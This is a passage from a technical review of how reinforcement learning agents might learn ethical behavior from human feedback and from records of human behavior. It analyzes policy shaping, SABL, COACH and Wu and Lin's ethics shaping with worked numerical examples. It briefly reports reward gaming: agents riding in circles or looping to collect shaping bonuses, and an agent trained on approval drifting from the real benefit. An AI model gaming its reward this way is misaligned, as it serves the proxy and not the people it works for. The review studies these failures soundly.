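Griffith and colleagues objected that nobody knows how many points a "good" is worth. In their approach, policy shaping, the trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and each label is evidence about which action the trainer considers best. They assume that the trainer knows the best action but that each label is correct only with probability C. Let D(a) be the number of "right" labels for action a minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that a is the best action in state s is then

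Pr(a | s) ∝ C^D(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of D over the other actions)

The symbol ∝ means that the agent computes this weight for every action and divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. For the delivery robot with C = 0.9, the calculation goes as follows.

| Labels so far | D(safe) | D(short) | Weight of safe | Weight of short | Probability that safe is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
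| "Right" for safe | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Also "wrong" for short | 1 | −1 | 9 | 0.11 | 98.8% |
| Also "wrong" for safe, by mistake | 0 | −1 | 10 | 1.11 | 90% |

With two actions, each net label in favor of the safe route multiplies that route's odds by C / (1 − C), which is 9 here. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels still essentially converts them to values. The objection is fair, but one can check C outside the algorithm by measuring how often a trainer is right, and no such check exists for the number of points assigned to a "good".

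The agent also learns from its task reward. It multiplies the probabilities above by its own estimate of which action is best, treating the two as independent evidence about the same question. This makes sense in a game, where the moves the trainer approves of also raise the score, but an ethical trainer often objects to the action that earns the most task reward. The more certain the agent is that a harmful action is best for the task, the more feedback it takes to stop it. Suppose experience has made the robot 95% sure that the short route is best. The two correct labels in the table still raise the probability of the safe route to 81%. If the robot is 99.9% sure, the same labels raise it to only about 7%.

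Griffith and colleagues used a simulated trainer. When the trainer commented on every move and was always right, their Pac-Man agent achieved 0.77 of the possible gain over an agent without feedback. Adding the feedback to the reward instead achieved 0.54. They also assumed that the trainer has only one right action in mind, so where a game offered several equally good moves, they subtracted 10 points from all but one.

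In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded games and marked moves as correct or bad. The researchers set C to 0.7 and judged each action separately, so several could count as good.

| Source of feedback | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
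| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

People did better than the simulated teacher because the simulation was based on only one way of winning and marked moves from other winning strategies as bad. The same problem would arise in ethics, where several actions are often acceptable and a teacher who approves of only one would wrongly teach the agent that the others are bad.

### Silence as feedback

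The volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves. Cederborg and colleagues found that the agent learned better if it counted silence as approval, even when they had told the volunteers that silence would count as disapproval. They caution that the recorded moves were better than random, so assuming approval would have helped anyway. An agent that received "good" for every recorded move also did better than one that received "bad" for every move.

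Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues had already modeled trainers' silence in 2014, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three probabilities: that the trainer misjudges an action (ε), stays silent about an action they consider right (μ⁺), and stays silent about one they consider wrong (μ⁻).

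| Response | Probability if the action is right | Probability if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| "Bad" | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

If a trainer usually praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one. It therefore counts against the action by about 6 to 1. If the trainer mostly criticizes, with the two values of μ swapped, silence counts in favor of the action by the same ratio. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence carries no information. A "good" favors the action by 19 to 1 in all three cases.

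Loftin and colleagues classified 125 participants as mainly giving praise, 93 as giving both praise and criticism, 6 as mainly giving criticism and 3 as doing little of either. These total 227, but the two studies had only 169 users, so they presumably counted some people more than once.

In both studies, people taught a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats approached from twelve points, and the dog had to move toward each rat. Of the 126 users in the first study, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the correct response to every rat in 53% of sessions with SABL and 17% with an algorithm similar to TAMER. SABL ignored silence in this study, so its advantage came from treating praise as evidence rather than as a score.

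The second study tested I-SABL, a version that works out the trainer's habits from the feedback itself. Of the 43 users, 26 finished. I-SABL mastered the task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for ordinary SABL. Many of the users had trained real dogs, and Loftin and colleagues think these users were more likely to rely on praise, which left ordinary SABL with less to learn from.

Another test with simulated trainers comes closest to what Abel and colleagues needed. The agent moved around a grid with 48 possible goals and two kinds of obstacle, each of which might or might not be forbidden, giving 192 possible reward functions. Entering a forbidden obstacle carried a penalty of 100. The agent received none of these rewards and had to infer the trainer's reward function from feedback, much as the agent in Cake or Death has to find out which ethical reward is correct. I-SABL needed 44 to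 76 steps on average, depending on the trainer's habits. SABL failed in most runs when it assumed that the trainer mostly criticized but the trainer mostly praised, because it treated silence about its mistakes as approval.

### Praise as a comment on progress

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL all assume that feedback depends only on the action and the situation, not on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption on an unreported number of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

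The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. For two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others an "alright" dog that made an unnecessarily long detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog made the long detour, and whether participants praised or criticized its first step depended on what the dog had done before. The step's average rating was 9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one.

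MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behavior:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

For example, suppose a trainer values the safe route at 10 and the short route at 0.

| How often the robot takes the safe route | Value of its current policy | Advantage of safe | Advantage of short |
|---|---|---|---|
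| 20% | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | −9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Praise for the safe route fades as the robot learns, while a lapse attracts more and more criticism.

The dog study only partly fits this model. A step that the dog always takes has an advantage of zero, but people who had seen the alright dog throughout gave it an average rating of −18.3. This was slightly lower than the rating from people who had seen a good dog deteriorate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps these participants were criticizing the dog for failing to improve, which the advantage does not capture.

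Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback f to adjust the parameters θ of the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α sets the size of each adjustment, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ makes the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves θ unchanged.

One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviors, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned only three of the five. In a separate demonstration, the trainer taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession. When the trainer later pressed the button only once for staying still, the robot drove off. The single press counted as a lower score than before, so the predicted reward for staying fell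 below that for moving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. However, a demonstration by one expert trainer is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can still behave suboptimally, whether the feedback expresses an advantage, a reward or a judgment about the policy. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges in all three cases.

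### When the praise stops

Suppose a trainer says "good" the first five times the delivery robot takes the safe route. The trainer then considers the matter settled and says nothing the next twenty times.

| Interpretation | After five "good"s | After twenty silences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, with silence as 0 | Average reward of 1 | Average reward of 0.2 |
| TAMER | Predicted praise of 1 | No change |
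| Policy shaping, C = 0.9 | 59,049 to 1 for the safe route | No change |
| SABL, assuming a trainer who mostly praises | About 2.5 million to 1 for the safe route | More than 2 billion to 1 against it |
| SABL, assuming a trainer who mostly criticizes | About 2.5 million to 1 for the safe route | Even stronger odds for it |
| COACH | Safe route more likely than before | No change |

In the fourth row, nine silences are enough to outweigh the five "good"s. The robot would then switch to the short route and harm somebody, even though the trainer had been satisfied all along. I-SABL could adjust its estimate of the trainer's habits, but it also assumes that those habits stay the same. Loftin and colleagues left the study of feedback that varies over time to future work.

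This case is quite likely. Cederborg and colleagues cite earlier findings that people stop rewarding an agent once it appears to have learned. Feedback could also decline because people get tired, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, but an algorithm has to cope with the decline whatever the reason.

The interpretations also differ when a trainer raises their standards. For example, a trainer might praise the robot ten times for driving slowly on a crowded pavement, then start criticizing it for this because it should stay off the pavement altogether. Under policy shaping, the first ten criticisms only bring the count back to zero. COACH keeps no count, so each criticism immediately makes the robot less likely to drive slowly on the pavement.

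### From tasks to moral judgments

None of these experiments tested moral judgments. People taught agents to play Tetris and Pac-Man, chase rats, walk around green squares and follow a ball. The rule against walking on green squares came closest to a moral prohibition, but the researchers had given participants that rule to teach. Because the researchers had set the goal or could read the score, they could check whether the feedback had worked. Someone teaching an agent ethics would have to supply the goal as well, and would have no score to check it against.

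Silence is also harder to interpret in ethics. People rarely praise each other for avoiding harm, so silence is the usual response to acceptable behavior, and it makes sense to treat it as mild approval. But people are also silent about harm they do not notice, so an agent that treats all silence as approval could learn that harm is acceptable when the trainer does not see it.

A more basic difficulty is that feedback comes after the action. Asking the question in Cake or Death harms no one, but an agent that kills three people and waits for a reaction learns too late that killing is wrong. Cederborg and colleagues had people comment on recordings so that everyone judged the same moves. An ethical agent could learn from comments on recordings or simulations in the same way, if these include the situations it later meets.

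### Whose feedback counts

Abel and colleagues worried that an agent might apply what one person taught it in a quite different context, which makes the choice of teacher more important. They suggested using either one responsible teacher or a combination of many people's preferences. The experiments above provide no evidence about which is better, because none of them had an agent learn from teachers who disagreed. Cederborg and colleagues, for example, trained a separate set of agents on each volunteer's feedback.

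Policy shaping and SABL are best suited to a single teacher, because both assume that there is one policy to discover, and one person's feedback is more likely to fit that assumption. But the agent then learns only what this person approves of. If the delivery robot's owner is its only teacher, the pedestrians it endangers have no influence on what it learns.

The existing formulas are poor at combining feedback from many people. Suppose 100 people each label one of the two routes "right", and 60 choose the safe route. With C = 0.9, policy shaping gives odds of 9²⁰ to 1 in its favor, or about 12 billion billion to 1. The result is nearly certain even though the public is divided, because the formula treats the other 40 people as having made independent mistakes about a question with one right answer. Even for a single teacher, Cederborg and colleagues call independence an approximation, since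 someone who misjudges a move once may well do so again. The same problem arises with records of human behavior, to which Wu and Lin later applied the formula.

Adding up scores creates a different problem. Some versions of TAMER and COACH let a trainer press a button several times to give stronger feedback. If three people each press "good" once and a fourth presses "bad" four times, the total is −1, whether the fourth person has much more at stake or just tends to press buttons more. Combining people's feedback in a utilitarian way requires a common scale for the strength of their preferences, which none of these methods provides.

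Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, propose relying less on human intuition to set rewards. They argue that an agent in a specialized field should learn from the mathematical models that experts there already use. For a drone that drops aid after a disaster, they base the reward on published equations that predict deaths, people affected and economic damage. They report that such rewards were more consistent than their hand-written ones and outperformed them on small grids. They do not claim that models can replace moral philosophy, and their own reward still depends on human judgment. It multiplies the three predictions together on the assumption that they are equally important, and it adds a hand-set 50 points for reaching the destination. Somebody affected by the disaster might reasonably object to weighing deaths and economic damage this way, and the equations cannot settle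 that disagreement.

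## Adding ethical rewards learned from ordinary human behavior

In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) used records of everyday human behavior, so nobody had to watch the agent and give feedback. They applied the formula that Griffith and colleagues had designed for "right" and "wrong" labels to these records, counting every recorded action as "right". Their method, ethics shaping, adds an ethical reward to the task reward where the agent's behavior differs sharply from the records.

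### Why they used everyday behavior

Wu and Lin describe a robot that shops in a supermarket. Its designer can easily reward it for finding items and checking out. But the robot may also come across a lost child, an elderly person who needs help or a wet floor that somebody should report, and few designers would think of a reward for each. Even if they did, a reward that suits one situation might be wrong in another.

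Wu and Lin give three reasons against having the robot learn from people by IRL. First, the designer would need many records of people doing the robot's own task, and these are expensive to collect and would probably come from a small group whose habits could bias the result. Second, people may do the task badly, and a robot that learns both the task and the ethics from them would copy their mistakes. Third, IRL by itself works poorly for norms that depend on what happened earlier, a point Wu and Lin take from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz.

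In ethics shaping, the agent learns the task from the designer's reward and only the ethics from records of human behavior, so the people recorded can be jogging, shopping or wandering about. The method assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. If people with very different goals all avoid an action, their reason probably has nothing to do with those goals. Wu and Lin limit the claim to norms that people follow regardless of their goals, such as helping injured people or not hitting animals while driving.

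*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* says this approach is meant to spare designers from having to codify ethics, so they would no longer need to be well versed in ethical decision-making. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, agree that this is an advantage, since a designer can reuse the ethical part of the reward and write only the task reward for each new task. They are less sure that the records of human behavior used for learning contain any ethics.

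### From recorded actions to an ethical reward

The algorithm works state by state. It counts how often people took each action in a state and turns the counts into a human policy, πᴴ(a | s), the probability that action a is the right one there. It describes the agent's current behavior by a second set of probabilities, which it computes from the Q-values:

πᴬ(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / κ )

Actions with higher Q-values get higher probabilities, and the number κ controls how strong this effect is. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the two policies differ in that state:

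D(s) = Σ πᴬ(a | s) · ln( πᴬ(a | s) / πᴴ(a | s) ), summed over all actions a

It is zero if the policies agree, and it becomes large if the agent favors actions that people hardly ever take. (Developers of language models later used a KL term too, for a different purpose.) The ethical reward for an action is

- −cₙ · D(s), if πᴬ(a | s) > πᴴ(a | s) and πᴴ(a | s) < τₙ
- +cₚ · D(s), if πᴬ(a | s) < πᴴ(a | s) and πᴴ(a | s) > τₚ
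- 0 otherwise

The agent trains on the sum of this ethical reward and the task reward. The threshold τₙ should be close to zero, so that the agent loses reward only for actions that people almost never take. The threshold τₚ should be high, so that the agent gains reward only for actions that people nearly always take but it neglects. In every other case, Wu and Lin assume that no ethical question arises. The designer chooses cₙ and cₚ, which set the weights of the penalties and bonuses. The paper gives no values for either threshold.

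Imagine that the delivery robot passes somebody who has fallen over. It can help or drive on. In the human policy the probability of helping is 0.95, and in the robot's current policy it is 0.2. The divergence is

0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.95) + 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.05) = −0.31 + 2.22 = 1.91

With τₚ at 0.9, helping earns a bonus of 1.91 times cₚ. Driving on has a probability of 0.05 in the human policy, so it also carries a penalty if τₙ is 0.1, but not if τₙ is 0.01. The bonus shrinks as the robot starts to behave like the people in the records:

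| How often the robot helps | Bonus for helping, with cₚ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.91 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 95% or more | 0 |

This is sensible if the aim is to correct the robot only where it goes wrong, but it means a large initial bonus may not be enough. Suppose helping takes one extra step, which reduces task reward by 1, and driving on carries no penalty. The initial bonus of 1.91 exceeds the lost reward, so the robot's estimate of the value of helping rises. But by the time the robot is indifferent between the two actions, the bonus has fallen to 0.83, which is less than the lost reward. The Q-value of helping therefore stays below that of driving on, and the robot drives on except during random exploration. With cₚ = 2, it would help if that took one extra step, but not two. The designer still has to know roughly how much task reward the robot could lose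 by behaving well, just as with a hand-written penalty.

The formula also does not account for how serious an action is. Wu and Lin mention cutting in line and hurting people as examples of behavior to penalize. If both were possible in the same state and people almost never did either, both would receive the same penalty, because D(s) depends only on the state.

### How a slim majority becomes near-unanimity

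The human policy comes from the formula for policy shaping, in which C is the probability that a label is correct. Because the records contain only positive examples, Wu and Lin first center the counts. They subtract the average count in a state from the count of each action, so that the results, Δ(a), add up to zero. The sum over all the other actions is then −Δ(a), and the formula simplifies:

πᴴ(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(−Δ(a)) = ( C / (1 − C) )^Δ(a)

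Centering does not change the result. It shifts every count in the state by the same amount, which multiplies every weight by the same factor, and that factor cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. The result does depend on the base of the power, which is 19 because Wu and Lin set C to 0.95.

If 52 of 100 people help and 48 do not, the centered counts are 2 and −2. The odds of helping are then 19⁴, or 130,321 to 1, a probability above 0.9999. The method therefore treats an almost evenly divided public as practically unanimous. The probability of helping would exceed any reasonable τₚ, and the probability of not helping would fall below any reasonable τₙ. The neutral case, which should cover matters people disagree on, would apply only when the counts were equal or nearly equal.

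The counts also affect the size of the reward. This table assumes, as before, that the robot helps 20% of the time:

| People who helped | People who did not | Share who helped | Helping in the human policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 95% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | above 99.99% | 23.1 |
| 52 | 48 | 52% | above 99.99% | 8.9 |
| 520 | 480 | 52% | above 99.99% | 93.7 |

When people are almost evenly split on a busy street, the reward is four times as large as when everyone acts the same way on a quiet one. The designer cannot correct this with cₙ and cₚ, because they are the same everywhere. The 0.95 in the earlier example corresponds to a single record of one person helping.

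Wu and Lin argue that ethical decisions become clearer as researchers collect more human data. Their formula would appear to produce this effect whether or not people agreed, because a lead of 4 in 100 becomes a lead of 40 in 1,000. As with feedback from many people, the formula treats disagreement as error.

A simple remedy is to use the plain share of people who took each action. A 52 to 48 split would then give 0.52 and 0.48. Neither passes a strict threshold, so the agent would receive no ethical reward and would follow its task reward, as Wu and Lin intended for such cases.

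### Three experiments with simulated people

Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in three small worlds of their own design because they considered Cake or Death and Burning Room, which have only a few states each, too small. In each world, they compared the SARSA algorithm with and without the ethical reward. SARSA adjusts a Q-value after each step using the reward it has just received and the Q-value of the action it takes next.

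| | Grab a Milk | Driving and Avoiding | Driving and Rescuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reach the milk in as few steps as possible | Avoid other cars, preferably driving straight | As in Driving and Avoiding |
| Ethics missing from the task reward | Comfort crying babies, do not walk over quiet ones | Do not hit wounded cats | Pick up elderly people with dementia from the road |
| Runs | 150 for task reward, 1,000 for babies | 150 | 150 |
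| Ethical result | Fewer babies hurt, more comforted | Significantly fewer cats hit | Significantly more people rescued |
| Effect on the task | Learned about as quickly | No significant difference in reward or collisions | Slightly lower reward, similar number of collisions |

All the "human" data in these experiments came from rules that Wu and Lin scripted, not from real people. The experiments therefore test only whether the algorithm can transfer a norm from recorded movements to an agent with a different goal. The whole approach depends on real people's movements containing the norm, which these experiments cannot test.

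In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to the milk in the opposite corner. It earns 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for each other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square but hurts a quiet one by doing so. The task reward includes neither effect. The 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, all earn the same task reward, so the robot can often avoid hurting babies without taking longer. The simulated people wandered at random, except that they avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95.

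The trained robot comforted more babies than the simulated people did. Wu and Lin explain that reinforcement learning passes a reward back to the steps that lead up to it, so the robot learns to plan a route past several crying babies, whereas the simulated people responded only to babies next to them. They conclude that ethics shaping can outperform human behavior in good deeds and is not limited by people's inadequate decisions. The explanation is plausible, and this is a real advantage over plain imitation. But the simulated people did not plan at all, and a real person who wanted to comfort babies would look around the room and walk to them.

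The robot also probably did not learn to comfort crying babies as such. Its state consists only of its position, and the same babies cry throughout, so it could do well by learning which squares to visit and which to avoid. If somebody moved the babies, it would still go to the old squares. *Developing Ethical Agents via Context-Sensitive Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) made the task more realistic by allowing babies to start crying at any time. With 16 babies, each position of the robot then has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations of crying and quiet babies, and ethics shaping would need records of people in each combination. Wang and colleagues returned to IRL and learned one reward function for each norm from expert demonstrations, plus a module that detects which norms apply. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of norms rather than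 the number of combinations.

Where no baby was near, the simulated people walked at random, so small differences in the counts for each direction are noise. If they left a square 28, 25, 24 and 23 times in the four directions, the formula would give the most common direction a probability above 99.98%, and the robot would earn a bonus for going that way. Wu and Lin report no such problem, but they also do not report how many walks they generated or how often the ethical reward applied where no baby was near. Perhaps they rescaled the counts as well as centering them, which would weaken the effect, or perhaps the best settings of cₙ and cₚ were small enough to hide it.

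The driving experiments use a simulated road on which the agent is faster than all the other cars and can go straight or steer into a neighboring lane. Its reward is -20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight. In the Driving and Avoiding experiment, wounded cats lie in some of the lanes. Wu and Lin write that the cats represent other possible victims, such as people injured in accidents. Their simulated drivers put avoiding the cats first and avoiding other cars second. Few real drivers would crash into a car to spare a cat, so this ranking is a moral judgment by the researchers. The resulting agent did not have significantly more collisions, however.

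Driving and Rescuing reverses the task. The agent rescues a person by driving through their position, which takes no time. In the simulation, the same movement kills a cat. The task reward is the same in both cases, so the agent's different behavior in the two experiments must come from the human records. This is good evidence that the algorithm works as Wu and Lin designed it to. It also shows that the agent's ethics depends completely on the records, since the same algorithm would have learned to run people over if the recorded drivers had done so.

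Rescuing people was harder than avoiding cats because there are usually several ways around a cat but only one way to reach a person. The agent with the ethical reward changed lanes more often and so lost some of the reward for driving straight, which Wu and Lin reasonably regard as a necessary sacrifice.

They also claim that ethics shaping makes exploration less dangerous, because the agent receives penalties while it is still learning and so makes fewer unethical decisions in total. This is a modest improvement on feedback from a trainer, because the records of human behavior exist before training begins and nobody has to notice the harm and react, although the agent still receives its first penalty only after it hurts a baby.

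For each algorithm, Wu and Lin report the best results over several settings, including cₙ and cₚ, but they do not define "best." If it includes the number of babies hurt, then tuning required someone to know that hurting babies was wrong and to count the cases, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. If it means only task reward, the tuning would tend to favor weak ethical rewards. Ordinary SARSA was also easy to beat, because it had no information about babies, cats or stranded people. Wu and Lin did not compare ethics shaping with IRL, the method they wanted to replace.

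### Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Engineers who used reward shaping knew it could go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote researchers who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

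The slides reduce the problem to a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, a move right earns 2 and a move left still earns −1. Going right and then left earns 1 in total, so an agent that does not discount future rewards does best to move back and forth forever, like the delivery robot that collected praise.

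Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when an added reward cannot cause this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move right still gains 3 but a move left now loses 3. Going right and left again costs 2, just as it did without shaping. More generally, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the discounted sum, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels out. If the final state has a potential of 0, the added rewards sum to

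F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

whatever route the agent takes. Shaping of this kind lowers or raises the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The optimal policies with the added reward are therefore exactly the optimal policies without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying the rewards by a positive number, any other change to them may lead to a policy that is worse by the original standard, unless the designer knows more about the particular MDP.

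This guarantee makes potentials unsuitable as ethical rewards, because a potential can steer a robot while it is learning but cannot make it give up task reward for somebody else's sake. A designer might give a potential of −5 to the place where the delivery robot harms somebody, hoping to keep it off the short route. With no discounting, the robot would lose 5 on arriving there and get 5 back on leaving, so the short route would still be worth 16 and the safe one 12. The two amounts also cancel with discounting, because the formula includes γ.

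Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. An agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its Q-values. The potentials act as a first guess, which experience corrects. If the guess is that a harmful route is bad but the task reward favors that route, the agent learns that the guess was wrong.

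Ethics shaping therefore has to add rewards that do not cancel out, and it deliberately gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Wu and Lin do not discuss the theorem, but they call the task reward in Grab a Milk defective, and there is no reason to preserve the optimal policy for a defective reward. They want a policy that does worse on the original reward, provided that it does so because the robot walks around the babies.

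Giving up the guarantee also removes some protection against agents collecting the same bonus repeatedly. In Grab a Milk, the robot's state does not record whether it has already comforted a baby, so it could in principle step off the baby's square and back on to earn another bonus. The penalty for each step and the shrinking bonus discourage this, and Wu and Lin report no such loops, but nothing rules them out. The ethical reward also changes whenever the agent's policy changes. The usual results about optimal policies assume a fixed reward for each action in each state, so they do not directly show which policy an agent with ethics shaping will converge to.

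### Whether common behavior is good behavior

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of (*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, 2022). A child who sees her sister share a toy learns something about what people do. If their mother then praises the sister, the child also learns that sharing is good. The records used in ethics shaping show only what people do, and Wu and Lin assume that people approve of what most people do. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) notes that an observer can learn descriptive norms directly, but treats the step from these to injunctive norms as a separate research question.

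Common behavior is not always right. Chaput and colleagues point out that people sometimes drive too fast and put others at risk, or act out of spite or jealousy. They conclude that a regulator, an ethicist or a concerned citizen would have to check whether the data is suitable, which they expect to be tedious because of its size and structure. If 70 of 100 drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, speeding is almost certain to be right under the counting formula, so an agent that keeps to the limit would be penalized.

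Rare behavior need not be wrong either. Sometimes an action is rare because it is difficult or expensive. If only 3 of 100 people stop for a man who has collapsed on a busy pavement, helping falls below a τₙ of 0.05, even if plain shares replace the counting formula. A robot that tended to help would lose reward for it and learn to pass by. In their introduction, Wu and Lin give passing an injured person without offering help as an example of the unethical behavior they want to prevent. Ethics shaping can make an agent better than the average person at following a norm that most people already follow, but when most people don't follow the norm, it teaches the agent not to follow it either.

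Wu and Lin respond to the concern about bias by requiring data from people with diverse goals, which addresses one kind of bias. In a public square, for example, commuters might turn toward the station, shoppers toward the shops and joggers toward the park, while all of them go around a child playing in the middle. In the combined data, the three directions are about equally common and hardly anyone walks into the child, so the differences due to people's goals cancel out and the norm they share remains.

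Combining data from people with many different goals removes only the biases that come from those goals, so a vice that people share remains. If drivers speed on their way to work, to the shops and to the park, combining their records leaves the proportion of speeding drivers as high as before.

The counting formula weakens even the valid part of this answer, because the formula works only if the goals cancel almost exactly. If 36 people turn toward the station and 32 turn in each of the other two directions, the formula makes it almost certain that turning toward the station is right. If the agent used plain shares instead, 36% would pass neither threshold. Plain shares would also solve the problem of the 70% of drivers who speed, since the agent would get no ethical reward either way. The agent would still be misled by habits that nearly everyone shares, such as ignoring the man on the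 pavement, but only by those.

A designer could remove the bad examples from the records, but that requires a moral judgment about each example. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a similar point about the Moral Machine, a website where people from more than 180 countries have given over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Researchers used the answers to infer how much value people place on different characteristics of potential victims, but those characteristics did not include race or ethnicity. The paper calls this omission an ethical choice. The result describes people inaccurately because it leaves out a widespread prejudice, and it is unsound as ethics because nobody examined the other preferences in the same way.

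Another option is to record what people approve of instead of what they do, since the two can differ greatly. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* reports that people generally want self-driving cars to make sacrifices if this saves more lives, but would rather other people's cars did so than their own. It adds that people's stated preferences often don't match their behavior. Approval has its own biases. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a driving agent trained on human judgments learned to sacrifice itself because the people rating its behavior rewarded apparent heroism rather than the best outcome. As training continued, the score from the learned reward leveled off while the real benefit kept falling. An agent trained on records of ordinary drivers would be unlikely to make this mistake, since they rarely sacrifice themselves, but it would learn their self-interest.

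Researchers can also judge actions by type instead of frequency. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses classifiers for attributes such as stealing, trespassing and physical harm to adjust a trained agent's policy as it plays a game, without changing its reward. Violations fell as the researchers strengthened the adjustment and were lowest at a strength of 0.8. The adjustment helped less with agents already trained to have an artificial conscience. Unlike a frequency count, a classifier can distinguish theft from an unusual but harmless action, but somebody has to decide which attributes matter.

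Common behavior also changes over time. Wu and Lin suggest keeping only recent records of each state in a queue, so that the agent stops receiving rewards for a norm that people have dropped. They offer this as an answer to the objection about norms that depend on earlier events, but it solves a different problem, since a robot can owe somebody an apology even when norms have not changed in years. They did not test the queue. Chaput and colleagues, who do not mention it, write that an agent of this type would probably need a new dataset and new training if society's norms changed. A queue would help with this, but the counting formula would make the changes abrupt. If 4 of the 52 people who helped stopped helping, the split would become 48 to 52, and the agent would go from near-certainty that helping is right to near-certainty that it is wrong.

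*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) makes a narrower claim than Wu and Lin, who wrote of universal guidelines. It aims for "normative alignment," which it presents as a form of descriptive ethics that applies only to the group of people who hold the norms. On those terms, an agent trained on pedestrians in one city would have learned how those pedestrians behave, but someone other than the agent would still have to decide whether it should behave the same way.

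## Switching between a reward-seeking policy and a constraint policy

Ethics shaping adds an ethical reward to the task reward, and the agent learns one policy from the sum. Researchers at IBM instead had agents learn separately what earns reward and what is acceptable, and combine the two only when choosing an action. The group began with a film recommender and moved on to Pac-Man.

### A recommender that learns what a guardian forbids

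A recommender that learns from ratings will suggest violent films to children if children rate them highly. Few parents would write a full set of rules for it, and fewer would comment on every suggestion. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) lets parents give examples in advance instead.

They treat the recommender as a contextual bandit. Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler chooses among several machines, called arms, and learns about an arm's payouts only by playing it. In the contextual version, the gambler first sees information about the situation, called the context, which affects what each arm pays. Playing an arm does not influence the next situation, which makes the problem much simpler than an MDP.

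In the teaching phase, the agent proposes actions and a teacher says whether each one is allowed. The teacher then leaves, and from that point the agent receives only ratings. For each arm it computes

σ · (predicted reward) + (1 − σ) · (predicted acceptability)

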